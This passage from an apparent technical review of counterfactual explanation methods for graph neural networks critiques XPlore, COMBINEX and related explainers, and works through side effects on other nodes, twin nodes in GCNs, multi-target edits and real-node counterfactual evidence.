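The paper gives two rules for the threshold. Its main description counts an edge as present if $\sigma(\bar{P}_{ij})$, the sigmoid of the edge's entry, is at least 0.5, while an appendix compares $\bar{P}_{ij}$ itself with 0.5. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the sigmoid rule puts the cut-off at $\bar{P}_{ij} = 0$, the value at which absent edges start.

| Edge before the first step | Sigmoid of the entry at least 0.5 | Entry at least 0.5 |
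|---|---|---|
| In the original graph | Present | Present |
| Absent, with noise | Present in half of cases | Absent |
| Absent, with noise and $\gamma = 0.01$ | Present in 54% of cases | Absent |
| Absent, without noise | Present | Absent |

Here $\gamma$ is the value that $\Gamma$ gives to every absent edge. De Sanctis and colleagues say that a small positive $\gamma$ makes absent edges more likely to be present at the start, which makes sense only under the sigmoid rule. De Sanctis lists a setting without noise as the best. With that setting, the search would start from a graph in which every node is linked to every other, if the sigmoid rule is applied as written.

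The published edit sizes suggest that this is more than a notation error. XPlore's "sparsity" is the number of structural edits divided by the number of nodes and edges in the original graph. On a graph-level version of Tree-Cycles, where each graph has 28 nodes and about 28 edges, the score is 2.7, or roughly 150 edits. At most about 28 of these can be deletions. Such a graph has about 350 unlinked pairs of nodes, and the sigmoid rule would link about 175 of them before the search began.

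The match is closer on MSRC, a dataset of graphs whose nodes are image regions. Linking half of the absent pairs would give a score of about 5.0, and the reported average is 5.06. XPlore needed only about two calls to the model to find a counterfactual there, so most of these edits are probably left over from the random start. If so, the label changes show that the model labels a graph full of random links differently, which explains little about the original image.

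Tree-Grid does not fit this pattern. Its score is 0.25, or about 32 edits, after an average of 15 calls. De Sanctis also ran XPlore on Tree-Cycles with a GCN variant that uses edge weights. The score fell to 0.31, but validity also fell, from 100% to 86%.

### What the feature edits add

The main test of XPlore's parts covers graph classification, with $\gamma = 0.01$ throughout. The table gives the share of graphs whose label changed on six of the fourteen datasets:

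| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | Edges added or deleted | Plus gated features | Plus free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 19.9% | 30.3% |
| BBBP | 22.3% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 79.8% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| TRIANGLES | 37.1% | 39.9% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 65.6% | 100% |

The MUTAG dataset used here has 188 molecules, far fewer than the 4,337 in the dataset called Mutag. Edge edits alone flipped the prediction for 86 of the 188. Also allowing gated feature changes raised this to 113, and free feature changes raised it to 127. Edge edits therefore made the largest difference on MUTAG. On AIDS, another set of molecules, edge edits alone flipped almost no predictions, and nearly every success needed feature changes.

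On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, gating did not help, while free scaling doubled the share of predictions flipped. Free scaling makes predictions easier to flip, but the extra flips may come from feature values that no real molecule has. MUTAG's features record each atom's element as a one in the matching column, so neither gating nor scaling them produces a molecule that a chemist could make.

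TRIANGLES has a similar problem. The model must count the triangles in a graph, and each node's features record its degree, the number of links it has. XPlore can change the recorded degree without changing the links, so the features no longer match the graph. The rise from 39.9% to 100% shows that the model relies heavily on the recorded degrees, but not which links would have to change to alter the count.

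On Tree-Cycles, gating lowered the share from 99.7% to 65.6%, although the gated search could still make every edit that the edge-only search could. A larger set of possible edits can contain more counterfactuals but also give the gradient search more ways to fail.

### XPlore on single nodes

Unlike most node-level explainers, XPlore searches the whole graph and may change any node's features, though its loss can include a penalty for changing other nodes' labels. De Sanctis and colleagues compared it with CF-GNNExplainer on five datasets and report an average gain of 62.3 percentage points in validity. De Sanctis gives the individual results:

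| Dataset | Nodes per graph | Node labels | Model accuracy | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 64 | 2 | 100% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| BZR | 36 | 10 | 99.9% | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 3 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| MSRC | 78 | 22 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 81.4% |
| Twitter | 4 | 1,323 | 3.4% | 26.5% | 100% |

The Twitter result means little because the model is nearly always wrong. It chooses among 1,323 labels, and its predictions are probably easy to move from one wrong label to another. XPlore's validity is 100%, but its fidelity score, here the share of cases where the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, is 0.034. That matches the model's accuracy, so nearly all of the predictions that changed were already wrong. Without Twitter, the average gain falls only to 59.5 points, so the weak model does not explain XPlore's lead.

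The choice of baseline matters more, because the sole baseline, CF-GNNExplainer, can only delete edges. A large gain over it shows that allowing more kinds of edits helps, but not whether adding edges or changing features was responsible. XPlore's variants were compared only on whole graphs, and the node-level results don't include edit sizes. Given the graph-level scores above 1, some of the node-level flips may also depend on many random links.

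BA-Shapes is the exception, because XPlore failed for 95% of nodes even though it could add edges and change features. CF-GNNExplainer changed 61% of labels on the original BA-Shapes, a single graph of 700 nodes, but only 2.4% on these smaller graphs. The two experiments used different graphs and models, but a gap this large casts some doubt on how well the CF-GNNExplainer baseline was set up.

All five datasets consist of small graphs. Searching all of a 36-node graph for one node's counterfactual is much like searching it for a graph-level one. In Cora, under the sigmoid rule with noise, the search would start with about 1.8 million random citations. It is hard to see what a flip from that starting point would explain about one paper.

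### How COMBINEX balances features and edges

Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, also extend CF-GNNExplainer to features, but their method can only delete edges. Its loss charges for the two kinds of edit separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_E + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_X.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ pushes the prediction towards a chosen new label, and $\eta$ switches it off once the label has changed. $\mathcal{L}_E$ penalises edge deletions and $\mathcal{L}_X$ penalises feature changes, so a larger $\alpha$ penalises feature changes more and deletions less. Giorgi and colleagues tried a constant $\alpha$, several schedules that lower it from 1 towards 0 during the search, and one that switches between 0 and 1 depending on which penalty is larger. They say that a variant with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 changes only features.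 The formula alone would not penalise deletions in that case, so the variant must also switch off the edge mask.

COMBINEX adds its changes to the features instead of multiplying, which allows it to turn a 0 into a 1. For continuous features, such as a measurement, it penalises the squared change and keeps the result between fixed limits. For discrete ones, such as Cora's word indicators, it passes the change through the function tanh, which keeps it bounded, and penalises its absolute size. The model sees fractional values during the search so that the gradient can flow, and a final step converts them to whole numbers. (The published pseudocode stores the fractional version as the counterfactual, although the text says that the final one uses whole numbers. Anyone reusing the method should check this, because 0.3 of a word is not an edit that an author could make.)

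These are the results for a GCN on CiteSeer, where the target is a paper, and on AIDS, where it is a whole molecule:

| Method | CiteSeer: labels changed | CiteSeer: features changed | AIDS: labels changed | AIDS: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBINEX, constant $\alpha$ | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| COMBINEX, features only | 100% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Random feature changes | 51% | 49% | 100% | 52% |
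| CF-GNNExplainer | 11% | None | 46% | None |

On CiteSeer, every version of COMBINEX that could delete edges deleted almost none. This may be because an edge disappears only once its mask entry, which starts at 1, has fallen to 0, whereas even the smallest step changes a feature, so the label usually flips before any edge is deleted. On AIDS, COMBINEX deleted 0.4% of the edges. The method can balance edge deletions and feature changes, but in these tests it changed almost only features.

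The features-only variant also made far smaller changes. It changed 0.1% of CiteSeer's 3,703 word indicators per paper, or about four, compared with roughly 115 with a constant $\alpha$. The weights in the loss would explain this, since $\alpha = 1$ applies the feature penalty in full. The schedule that lowers $\alpha$ exponentially soon reduces that penalty to almost zero, and it changed 31% of the features.

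Random feature changes flipped the prediction for every molecule in AIDS but for only half of the papers in CiteSeer. Perfect validity on AIDS therefore doesn't show that a method is better than random, and COMBINEX's advantage there is that it changed a sixth as many features. On CiteSeer, COMBINEX had higher validity and also changed fewer features.

COMBINEX's lead over CF-GNNExplainer is harder to interpret. Deleting the edges that CF-GNNExplainer marked changed 11% of labels on CiteSeer in the COMBINEX experiments, but 70% in those of Tan and colleagues. For CF², Tan and colleagues' own method, the figures were 1% and 71%. The models and settings differ, so COMBINEX's lead over the deletion methods could be much smaller elsewhere.

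Giorgi and colleagues report how many features changed but not which nodes they belonged to. COMBINEX's feature matrix has a row for every node in the graph it edits, so a counterfactual for one paper may consist entirely of changes to words in the papers it cites. Fixing every row except the target's would restrict the search to changes that the paper's own authors could make. Running both searches would show how many targets have a counterfactual only when their neighbours' features can change too.

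## Keeping the labels of other nodes fixed

In a shared graph like Cora, an edit made to explain one paper's predicted topic can also change the predicted labels of other nodes. For example, changing the words in a neighbouring paper may change that neighbour's own predicted topic. These side effects don't occur between molecules in Mutag, because each is a separate input.

De Sanctis gives the example of James, a young researcher in a co-authorship network whose grant application fails. A single paper with an influential professor would get it approved. But that new link also puts James's lab colleagues two steps away from the professor, so the model's predictions for their applications may change too.

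### How far an edit reaches

The reach of an edit is the set of nodes whose outputs it can change. In an undirected graph, a feature edit at node $w$ reaches every node within $L$ hops of $w$, because these are the nodes whose receptive fields contain $w$.

The same reversal works for edges. With plain averaging, adding or deleting an edge reaches the nodes within $L-1$ hops of either endpoint. In a GCN, the degree weights extend this to $L$ hops. (The shortest path to the nearer endpoint never uses the edge itself, so it makes no difference whether one counts hops before or after the edit.)

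Suppose every node has four links, the graph has no short loops and the model has two layers. These are the numbers of nodes that one edit can reach, counting the target:

| Edit | Plain averaging | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one node's features | 17 | 17 |
| Deleting an edge | 8 | 26 |
| Adding an edge between distant nodes | 10 | 34 |

The problem is worse in graphs with a few very well-connected nodes. In BA-Shapes, a feature edit in a three-layer model would reach about 304 of the 700 nodes on average, which is also the average neighbourhood size. In a GCN, deleting an edge affects at least as many nodes as editing the features of either endpoint.

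Most of the nodes that an edit reaches will keep their labels, because their outputs move only slightly, but even a small edit can change several labels. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) show a part of the social network Reddit where adding one node with a single edge caused the model to misclassify nine nodes. They designed the attack to cause misclassifications and could choose the new node's features freely, so an explainer's edits should usually change fewer labels.

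Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, another attack method, define the nodes at risk from changes to one node's features. For node $i$, the set is

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \{j \in \mathcal{N}_i : \psi^j(X + \epsilon, A) \neq \psi^j(X, A) \text{ for some } \epsilon \in \mathcal{P}_i\},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the nodes within a few hops of $i$, $\psi^j$ is the predicted label of $j$, and $\mathcal{P}_i$ contains the allowed changes to the features of $i$. An attacker looks for nodes with a large $\mathcal{M}_i$. An explainer that wants to spare other nodes could use the same definition to look for places with a small one. Each node in the set may need a different change, however, so $\mathcal{M}_i$ gives the possible side effects of editing $i$ and not those of any particular edit.

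### Why explainers miss side effects

The losses of CF-GNNExplainer, ATEX-CF and COMBINEX have no term for the labels of other nodes. A search that uses only the target's output cannot distinguish an edit that flips only the target's label from one that also flips the labels of other nodes.

In a GCN with $L$ layers, deleting an edge can affect the target even when the edge's far end is $L+1$ hops away, and the deletion can also affect nodes up to $L$ hops beyond that end. Side effects can therefore appear up to $2L+1$ hops from the target. With two layers that is five hops, while the subgraph in ATEX-CF stops at three, so the subgraph that the explainer already uses is too small for checking the other nodes' outputs. Outputs near the border of a subgraph are also unreliable, because those nodes have lost some of their neighbours.

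The simple remedy is to run the model on the full graph before and after the edit and compare all the labels. The first run can be reused for every target, so each explanation needs only one more run. CF-GNNExplainer already runs its model 500 times per target, although on a smaller graph.

### A four-node example

Four nodes form the path $b$–$t$–$a$–$c$. The model takes the mean feature over each node and its neighbours, and labels the node 1 if the mean is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Node $a$ has a feature of 1.0 and the other three have 0.3. The target $t$ scores $(0.3 + 1.0 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.533$, so its label is 1. Each of these five edits changes it to 0:

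| Edit | *t* | *a* | *b* | *c* | Other labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.650 | – |
| Lower the feature of *a* to 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.550 | *a* |
| Lower the feature of *t* to 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.650 | *a* |
| Lower the feature of *b* to 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.650 | None |
| Delete *t*–*a* | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.650 | None |
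| Add *t*–*c* | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.533 | None |

The three feature edits are the same size and have the same effect on $t$, but two of them also flip the label of $a$. An explainer that scores edits only by the target's label and the size of the change ranks all three equally.

No value of $t$'s feature flips $t$'s label alone. If that feature is $x$, $t$ and $a$ both score $(x + 1.3)/3$, so their labels always change together. A person in $t$'s position who can edit only their own record cannot change their own label without changing their neighbour's. They could still remove the link to $a$, which flips only $t$'s label.

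The result also depends on how the explainer measures distance. A penalty on squared changes favours spreading the edit over all three features. Lowering each by 0.034 brings $t$ just below 0.5 and leaves $a$ at 0.511, so no other node flips. A penalty on the number of changed features favours one of the single edits, and which one the explainer returns is a matter of chance.

Node degrees further complicate keeping other labels fixed in a GCN, because an edit can change a lower-degree node's output more than the target's. Suppose the GCN has one layer and no nonlinearity, and the target $v$ and another node $u$ both receive messages from $w$. If a change to $w$'s features moves $v$'s output by $\delta$, it moves $u$'s output by $\delta\sqrt{d_v/d_u}$. For example, if $v$ has degree 9 and $u$ has degree 4, $u$'s output moves 1.5 times as far. The formula also holds when $w$ is the target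 itself, so editing a well-connected target's own features changes the outputs of its less connected neighbours more than its own.

### Hard and soft constraints

There are two ways to build other nodes' labels into the search. A hard constraint rejects every edited graph in which a protected node changes its label. With $K$ as the set of protected nodes, the problem becomes

$$\min_{G'} \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G', v) \neq f(G, v) \ \text{ and } \ f(G', u) = f(G, u) \text{ for all } u \in K.$$

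$K$ can contain every node except the target, or only some of them, such as customers who already have a loan. Protecting more nodes can only remove candidates, so the smallest counterfactual stays the same size or grows, and sometimes none is left. In the four-node example, protecting every node except the target does not make the smallest counterfactual larger if the explainer may edit $b$'s feature or the edges. If it may edit only $t$'s feature, no counterfactual remains.

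Such a constraint is easy to add to a method like CF-GNNExplainer, which already checks the target's label in every round. The method would store a candidate only if the target's label changes and the protected labels do not. But this check does not guide the search, so the gradient may keep leading to edits that the check rejects. The explainer would then report a failure even if an acceptable counterfactual exists.

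A soft constraint allows other nodes' labels to change but penalizes such changes in the loss. Counting the changed labels would give gradient descent no direction, so the penalty has to grow gradually as a node approaches the decision boundary.

### XPlore's soft constraint

De Sanctis and colleagues describe a soft constraint of this kind for XPlore. They explain in one sentence that the loss can preserve the labels of nodes other than the target by using binary cross-entropy with logits. This function takes a model's raw scores and grows as they move away from the desired labels. They give no formula, but for two classes the following reconstruction fits their description:

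$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(v) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda \sum_{u \neq v} \ell_u, \qquad \ell_u = -\left[y_u \log p'_u + (1 - y_u)\log(1 - p'_u)\right].$$

Here $y_u$ is the label (0 or 1) of node $u$ before the edit, and $p'_u$ is the model's predicted probability of label 1 after the edit. The weight $\lambda$ is part of the reconstruction. With more than two classes, each node would have one such term per class.

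Using the predicted label for $y_u$ rather than the true one makes sense because the aim is to keep the model's other decisions unchanged. The difference is large when the model is inaccurate. On XPlore's Twitter dataset, where only 3.4% of predictions were correct, a penalty based on true labels would push the search to change nearly every other node's prediction.

The four nodes show how this penalty behaves. Let the model turn a score $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid $\sigma(10(s - 0.5))$. This table gives the change in $\sum \ell_u$ after each edit:

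| Edit | Other labels changed | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature of *a* to 0.8 | *a* | +0.61 |
| Lower the feature of *t* to 0.1 | *a* | +0.25 |
| Lower the feature of *b* to 0.1 | None | −0.08 |
| Delete *t*–*a* | None | −0.34 |
| Add *t*–*c* | None | +0.34 |

The penalty is correctly smaller for lowering $b$'s feature than for lowering that of $t$ or $a$. But it is larger for adding $t$–$c$, which changes no other label, than for lowering $t$'s feature, which flips $a$'s label. This is because cross-entropy depends on the model's confidence in each label, and adding $t$–$c$ greatly reduces its confidence in $c$'s label, even though that label stays the same.

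The same property can lead the search to make irrelevant edits. For example, suppose the search changes the features directly, with $\lambda = 1$, $\log p$ as the target's prediction loss and no distance penalty. The first gradient step then lowers $b$'s feature at a rate of 1.99 and $t$'s at 0.60, and raises $a$'s at 0.91. It changes $c$'s feature fastest, raising it at a rate of 2.30, although this has no effect on the target and only makes the model more confident about $a$ and $c$. The new penalty continues to drive such edits after the target has flipped and the prediction loss has switched off.

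A penalty that stays at zero until a node's label is close to changing would avoid most of this. One option, similar to the counterfactual term in CF², is $\max(0, \gamma - m_u)$, where $m_u$ is the score of node $u$'s original label minus the highest score among the other labels. With a small $\gamma$, the penalty for node $u$ would affect the search only once its label was about to change.

The published results don't show how well XPlore's constraint works. De Sanctis and colleagues report validity, edit size, running time and the similarity of the graphs before and after the edit, among other metrics, but not how many other labels stay the same. The related thesis by De Sanctis doesn't report this either. The paper and the thesis both list the settings tried for the learning rate, $\beta$, the number of rounds and the starting value of absent edges, but none for a weight like $\lambda$.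 Their ablation tests don't compare results with and without the constraint either, so the node-level experiments may have run without it.

This would be worth measuring because XPlore may start its search from a graph full of random links. A typical BZR graph would gain about 300 links, and if many remained in the final edit, the edit probably changed many labels besides the target's. The share of preserved labels should be calculated only over nodes that the edit can affect, since including distant nodes can hide the changes. If an edit in Cora can affect 30 other papers and changes the labels of nine, 99.7% of all other labels are preserved, but only 70% of those the edit can affect.

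### When no feature edit can separate two nodes

A hard constraint is sometimes impossible to satisfy. In a GCN, this happens when the target has a twin, an adjacent node with exactly the same other neighbours.

The proof uses the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$. Row $u$ holds the weights of the messages that $u$ receives. The message from node $w$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$ if $w$ is $u$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise.

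Let $u$ and $v$ be twins. Because of the self-loops, rows $u$ and $v$ of $\hat{A}$ both have non-zero entries at $u$, at $v$ and at their shared neighbours. The two nodes also have the same degree, so the rows are identical. A layer's output for a node depends on the previous layer only through that node's row of $\hat{A}$, so the twins have identical representations after every layer and always receive the same label.

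This is true for any learned weights, number of layers and features. The twins' own features can be completely different, because the model mixes them in the same proportions for both. No feature edit anywhere in the graph can therefore change one twin's label and preserve the other's. In a loan network, a GCN would give the same decision to all four members of a family with ties only to one another, whatever their incomes.

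An edge edit can give twins different labels. For example, suppose three nodes $u$, $v$ and $w$ form a triangle and have features 0.9, −0.6 and 0. The model is a one-layer GCN with a learned weight of 1, and the sign of a node's output determines its label. All three degrees are 3, counting self-loops, so every node's output is $(0.9 - 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.1$ and every label is positive. Lowering $v$'s feature below −0.9 would make all three labels negative. Deleting the edge $u$–$v$ instead gives outputs of 0.45 for $u$, −0.30 for $v$ and 0.12 for $w$, so only $v$'s label changes.

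Deleting the link between twins with identical features leaves them interchangeable. The edit has to treat them differently, for example by removing only one twin's link to a shared neighbour.

Plain averaging has the same limitation as the GCN, but many other models do not. A model can distinguish twins if it treats a node's own representation differently from its neighbours'. De Sanctis uses a GCN variant that does this by adding each node's previous representation to its new one. Attention networks can usually distinguish twins as well, because their attention weights depend on the features of the receiving node.

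Exact twins are easy to find before a search begins, so an explainer could report at that point that the constraint cannot be met. Near-twins, which share most of their neighbours and have similar degrees, are harder to handle because most feature edits affect them similarly. Changing one node's label without changing the other's may require a large or unusual edit.

### Should the other labels stay fixed?

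One reason to keep other nodes' labels fixed is to make the explanation specific to the target. An edit that also flips 20 other nodes seems to describe that part of the graph rather than the target in particular. This is a good argument when the question is a comparison, such as why one applicant was rejected and a similar one approved, because the explanation then has to change the first decision without changing the second.

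The argument is weaker if the question is only why $t$ has label 1. In the four-node example, the main reason is $t$'s link to $a$, the only node with a feature above 0.5. Lowering $a$'s feature reveals this cause, even though other nodes share it. The feature edit that flips only $t$ instead changes $b$, whose low feature was already pulling $t$ towards label 0. Deleting the edge $t$–$a$ is better than either feature edit because it identifies $a$ and has no side effects.

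Another reason is that advice to one person should not harm others. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, make this case for recourse. They borrow the economic distinction between private costs, which fall on the person who acts, and external costs, which fall on everyone else. For a model $M$, a person's edited record $x'$ and the desired decision $y^*$, their search minimises

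$$\text{yloss}(M(x'), y^*) + \lambda_1\,\text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\,\text{extcost}(x').$$

The first term is small when the person gets the desired decision, $\text{cost}$ is the person's own effort, and $\text{extcost}$ is the burden on others.

Their experiments use ordinary tables of records, where one person's edit cannot directly affect another's prediction, so the harm comes from retraining. In each of 50 rounds, 5% of the people with the unwanted label followed their advice, and the model then trained further on the changed data. On an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, the final models' predictions differed from the original models' for up to nearly 25% of people. Some people can therefore get a different decision without receiving or following any advice.

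Altmeyer and colleagues test two versions of the external cost. One is the model's loss on the edited record, with the desired decision treated as correct. The other is the distance from the edited record to the average person who already has that decision. Both were meant to keep the retrained model close to the original, and they reduced the shifts on the artificial data, but neither counts the people whose decisions change.

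A graph makes that count possible even without retraining, because one edit can change several decisions straight away. A direct version of the external cost would be

$$\text{extcost}(G') = \sum_{u \neq v} c_u \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the decision for } u \text{ is worse in } G' \text{ than in } G],$$

where $c_u$ is the size of the loss to person $u$. Suppose Bob has an income of 6, four ties and a loan. If a friend follows advice to drop the tie with him, he has three ties left, and the bank's rule would reject him.

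This does real harm only if somebody carries out the edit, the bank runs the model again for the other people affected, and the new decisions are worse for them. The bank may rerun the model for pending applications but not for loans it has already paid out. If James's paper with the professor also gets a colleague's grant approved, nobody has a reason to prevent it, but a constraint that fixes every label would rule the edit out. For advice, it is therefore better to forbid only the label changes that make someone worse off.

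Even that would not account for every harm to other people. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that people seeking recourse often compete for scarce resources. If a funder can pay for only ten grants, James's success means somebody else misses out, even if the model's label for every other applicant stays the same. They leave open how to weigh one person's gain against other people's losses. One suggestion they make for future work is to look for outcomes in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

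Fixing the other labels can also be wrong, because the correct labels of related nodes may change together. For example, deleting one edge of a six-node ring in Tree-Cycles leaves a chain, so all six nodes should lose the label "in a ring". A hard constraint would reject this edit if the model correctly relabelled all six nodes. It would accept the edit only if the model changed the target's label but still labelled the other five "in a ring". The constraint would therefore select for this error, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness.

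A constraint can also make the explainer add edits that do not affect the target. Lowering the feature of $a$ to 0.8 flips both $t$ and $a$. If the explainer also raises the feature of $c$ from 0.3 to 0.5, $a$ returns to 0.533 and keeps its label. The result satisfies the hard constraint, but the edit to $c$ has no effect on $t$, because $c$ is two hops away and the model has only one layer. A person who asked about $t$ would struggle to see why the answer includes $c$. The explainer would also need to search beyond the target's receptive field to find such edits.

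Finally, side effects on other nodes do no harm if the edit is never carried out. A developer who wants to know why a model mislabelled a paper can test any change on a copy of the graph, and the side effects are then useful information. If changing one hub's features flips the labels of nine papers, the developer learns that the model relies heavily on that hub, which a search constrained to keep other labels fixed would tend to hide.

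Whether to keep the labels of other nodes fixed should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation. For debugging, it makes more sense to search without the constraint and list the other labels that changed. For advice, it is reasonable to forbid edits that make others worse off, provided the explainer marks any edits it added only to protect other people. For a comparison between particular nodes, the explainer should place a hard constraint on those nodes only.

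### Several targets at once

A user may also want to change several labels with one edit. For example, a company might ask what would make its model stop flagging a whole group of accounts. De Sanctis and colleagues mention this as a natural extension of XPlore, and Tao and colleagues design their attack for a set of targets. The attack's objective counts how many targets the model misclassifies, so changing four labels out of five still counts as partial success. The designer of an explainer has to decide whether such a result is acceptable.

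For a set of targets $T$, the reconstructed loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(v) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda \sum_{u \notin T} \ell_u.$$

Each target's prediction loss switches off when its label flips and comes back on if a later edit undoes the flip.

Targets that share a cause can take fewer edits to change together than separately. In the four-node example, lowering $a$'s feature to 0.8 changes the labels of $t$ and $a$ with a single edit. If the targets are $t$ and $c$, lowering it to 0.6 changes both labels but also changes $a$'s label. Deleting the edges $t$–$a$ and $a$–$c$ changes only the labels of $t$ and $c$, but takes two edits.

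Edits that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose a user wants $t$ to change from 1 to 0 and $b$ from 0 to 1. Lowering $b$'s feature by 0.2 makes the first change, and raising it by 0.4 makes the second. Applying both gives $b$ a feature of 0.5, which leaves $t$ with a score of 0.6 and $b$ with 0.4, so neither label changes.

The conflict is harder to spot when the edits involve different parts of the graph. Deleting $t$–$a$ also changes $t$'s label to 0. But $t$ and $b$ are then linked only to each other, so this model always gives them the same label. If $b$'s feature then rises to 0.7, both score exactly 0.5 and get label 1.

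A joint search can still find an answer. Lowering $a$'s feature to 0.4 and raising $b$'s to 0.7 gives $t$ a score of 0.467 and $b$ a score of 0.5, as required. These edits also flip $a$ and $c$, so all four labels have changed. A third edit, raising $c$'s feature to 0.8, restores $a$ and $c$ to label 1 without affecting the two targets.

Yang and colleagues first find the best feature change at node $i$ for each nearby node separately. They then merge into one only the changes that lead to the same wrong label, because changes towards different labels can weaken each other. They score node $i$ by the largest group of nearby nodes that it can push to a single label. An attacker loses little by ignoring the nodes outside this group, but a user who asked about a particular set of nodes needs an answer for all of them.

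## Real nodes as counterfactuals, and explanations that survive changes elsewhere

An edit made for one node can change its neighbours' predicted labels, and edits made for several nodes can cancel each other out. An explainer avoids both problems by returning a real node that resembles the target but has a different predicted label, instead of editing the graph.

A shared graph also changes on its own, as papers gain citations and customers make new transactions. An explanation that is correct today may fail after an edge appears or disappears elsewhere in the graph, so some methods search for explanations that remain correct after such changes.

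### A real node with another label

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, call a real node of this kind "counterfactual evidence". For a target $v$ and a set of test nodes $V_{\text{test}}$, the best evidence is

$$\arg\max_{u \in V_{\text{test}},\ f(G,u) \neq f(G,v)} \text{KS}(v, u),$$

where KS measures how similar the two nodes and their neighbourhoods are. There is no minimum similarity, so the search returns a node whenever any test node has a different label, even if the match is poor. A global version looks for the most similar pair with different labels anywhere in the test set.

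To compute KS, each node starts with its own features, $x_v^0 = x_v$, and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbours:

$$x_v^{l+1} = \alpha\, x_v^l + \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{N}(v)|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \cos(x_v^l, x_u^l)\, x_u^l.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much of its own vector a node keeps. After $L$ rounds, each node's vectors from all rounds are summed, and $\text{KS}(v,u)$ is the cosine similarity between the two nodes' sums. The procedure imitates message passing but uses none of the model's learned weights, so the same similarities can be used for any GNN, but they may not reflect how similarly a particular model processes the two nodes.

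The formula also ignores some differences that can affect a model's prediction. It averages over neighbours, so the number of neighbours can have no effect on the score. Suppose Alice has three ties, Bob has four, both have an income of 6, and all their friends have identical features. With one round of mixing, Alice and Bob have a KS of exactly 1, and so do Alice and an approved applicant with 40 such ties. Alice can learn from Bob's approval that one more tie might be enough, and she can learn much less from the other applicant's, but KS ranks the two equally.

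The cosine weights have a similar effect, because a neighbour that shares no words with a paper gets a weight of zero. Two papers with the same wording can therefore have a KS of 1 even if one cites only biology papers and the other only physics papers.

### Searching thousands of nodes

The simplest search compares the target with every test node that has a different label. Qiu and colleagues speed this up by grouping similar vectors into ten clusters and searching only the target's cluster. The best match for a target near the edge of its cluster may be in a neighboring cluster, so they build 50 clusterings. Each new clustering gives more weight to nodes that were previously near a border, and the search uses the one that places the target deepest inside a cluster.

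The index makes a query roughly ten times faster, and the matches were about as similar to the target as those from the full search. Building the index took 159 seconds for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, and 25 minutes for a network of 1.57 million Amazon products. However, the indexed search finds nothing if a cluster contains only nodes with the target's label.

### What matched pairs show

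If two nearly identical papers have the same topic but different predicted topics, at least one prediction is wrong. The most similar pairs should therefore contain many errors. On Cora and PubMed, a GCN was much less accurate on the top global pairs than on the whole test set. Fine-tuning the PubMed model on the top 1,200 pairs also improved its accuracy on the remaining test nodes. Qiu and colleagues do not compare this with fine-tuning on randomly chosen nodes, so some of the gain may come from more labelled data.

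They also use matched pairs to look for discrimination in Bail, a dataset of 18,876 defendants in US state courts. For a defendant with a given feature value, such as being white, they calculate the score as the share of the ten best matches that lack this value. Being white had the highest score of any value in a GCN, at 0.55, but ranked sixth in FairGNN, a model designed to reduce bias.

The score itself fell only to 0.48, so the improvement is smaller than it sounds. The rank dropped mostly because the scores of other values, such as time served, rose to as much as 0.79. The score also depends on how common a value is. If 45% of defendants were white, matches chosen at random would give white defendants an average score of 0.55. A better test would compare these matches with equally similar nodes that have the *same* predicted label.

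Editing the sensitive feature gives a more direct answer. Changing race flipped the prediction for 2,947 defendants in Bail, and changing gender flipped it for 61 customers in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank clients. Qiu and colleagues object to edited counterfactuals because people cannot change these features on request and the edited person does not exist. This is a good objection to using such edits as advice, but for an audit they are stronger evidence than a real match because nothing else about the person changes. A real match may differ in gender, income and four friendships at once, so an auditor cannot tell which difference mattered.

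Copying the match's features into the target's record one at a time, as Chaidos and colleagues do with patients, would narrow this down. But the edited records may be implausible and the edits may have side effects, problems that using real nodes avoids.

Real matches also raise a privacy problem. Prado-Romero and colleagues warn that counterfactual examples can reveal sensitive information to the people who receive them. When the counterfactual is a real node, explaining one applicant's rejection means disclosing another applicant's file. An auditor may be entitled to see that file, but the rejected applicant usually is not.

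### Matching whole graphs

For graph classification, the same idea means searching a dataset for a similar graph with a different label. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Abrate and Bonchi, 2021) uses this search as a baseline. Its graphs represent the brains of 101 children, 49 of them with autism, and link regions whose activity is strongly correlated.

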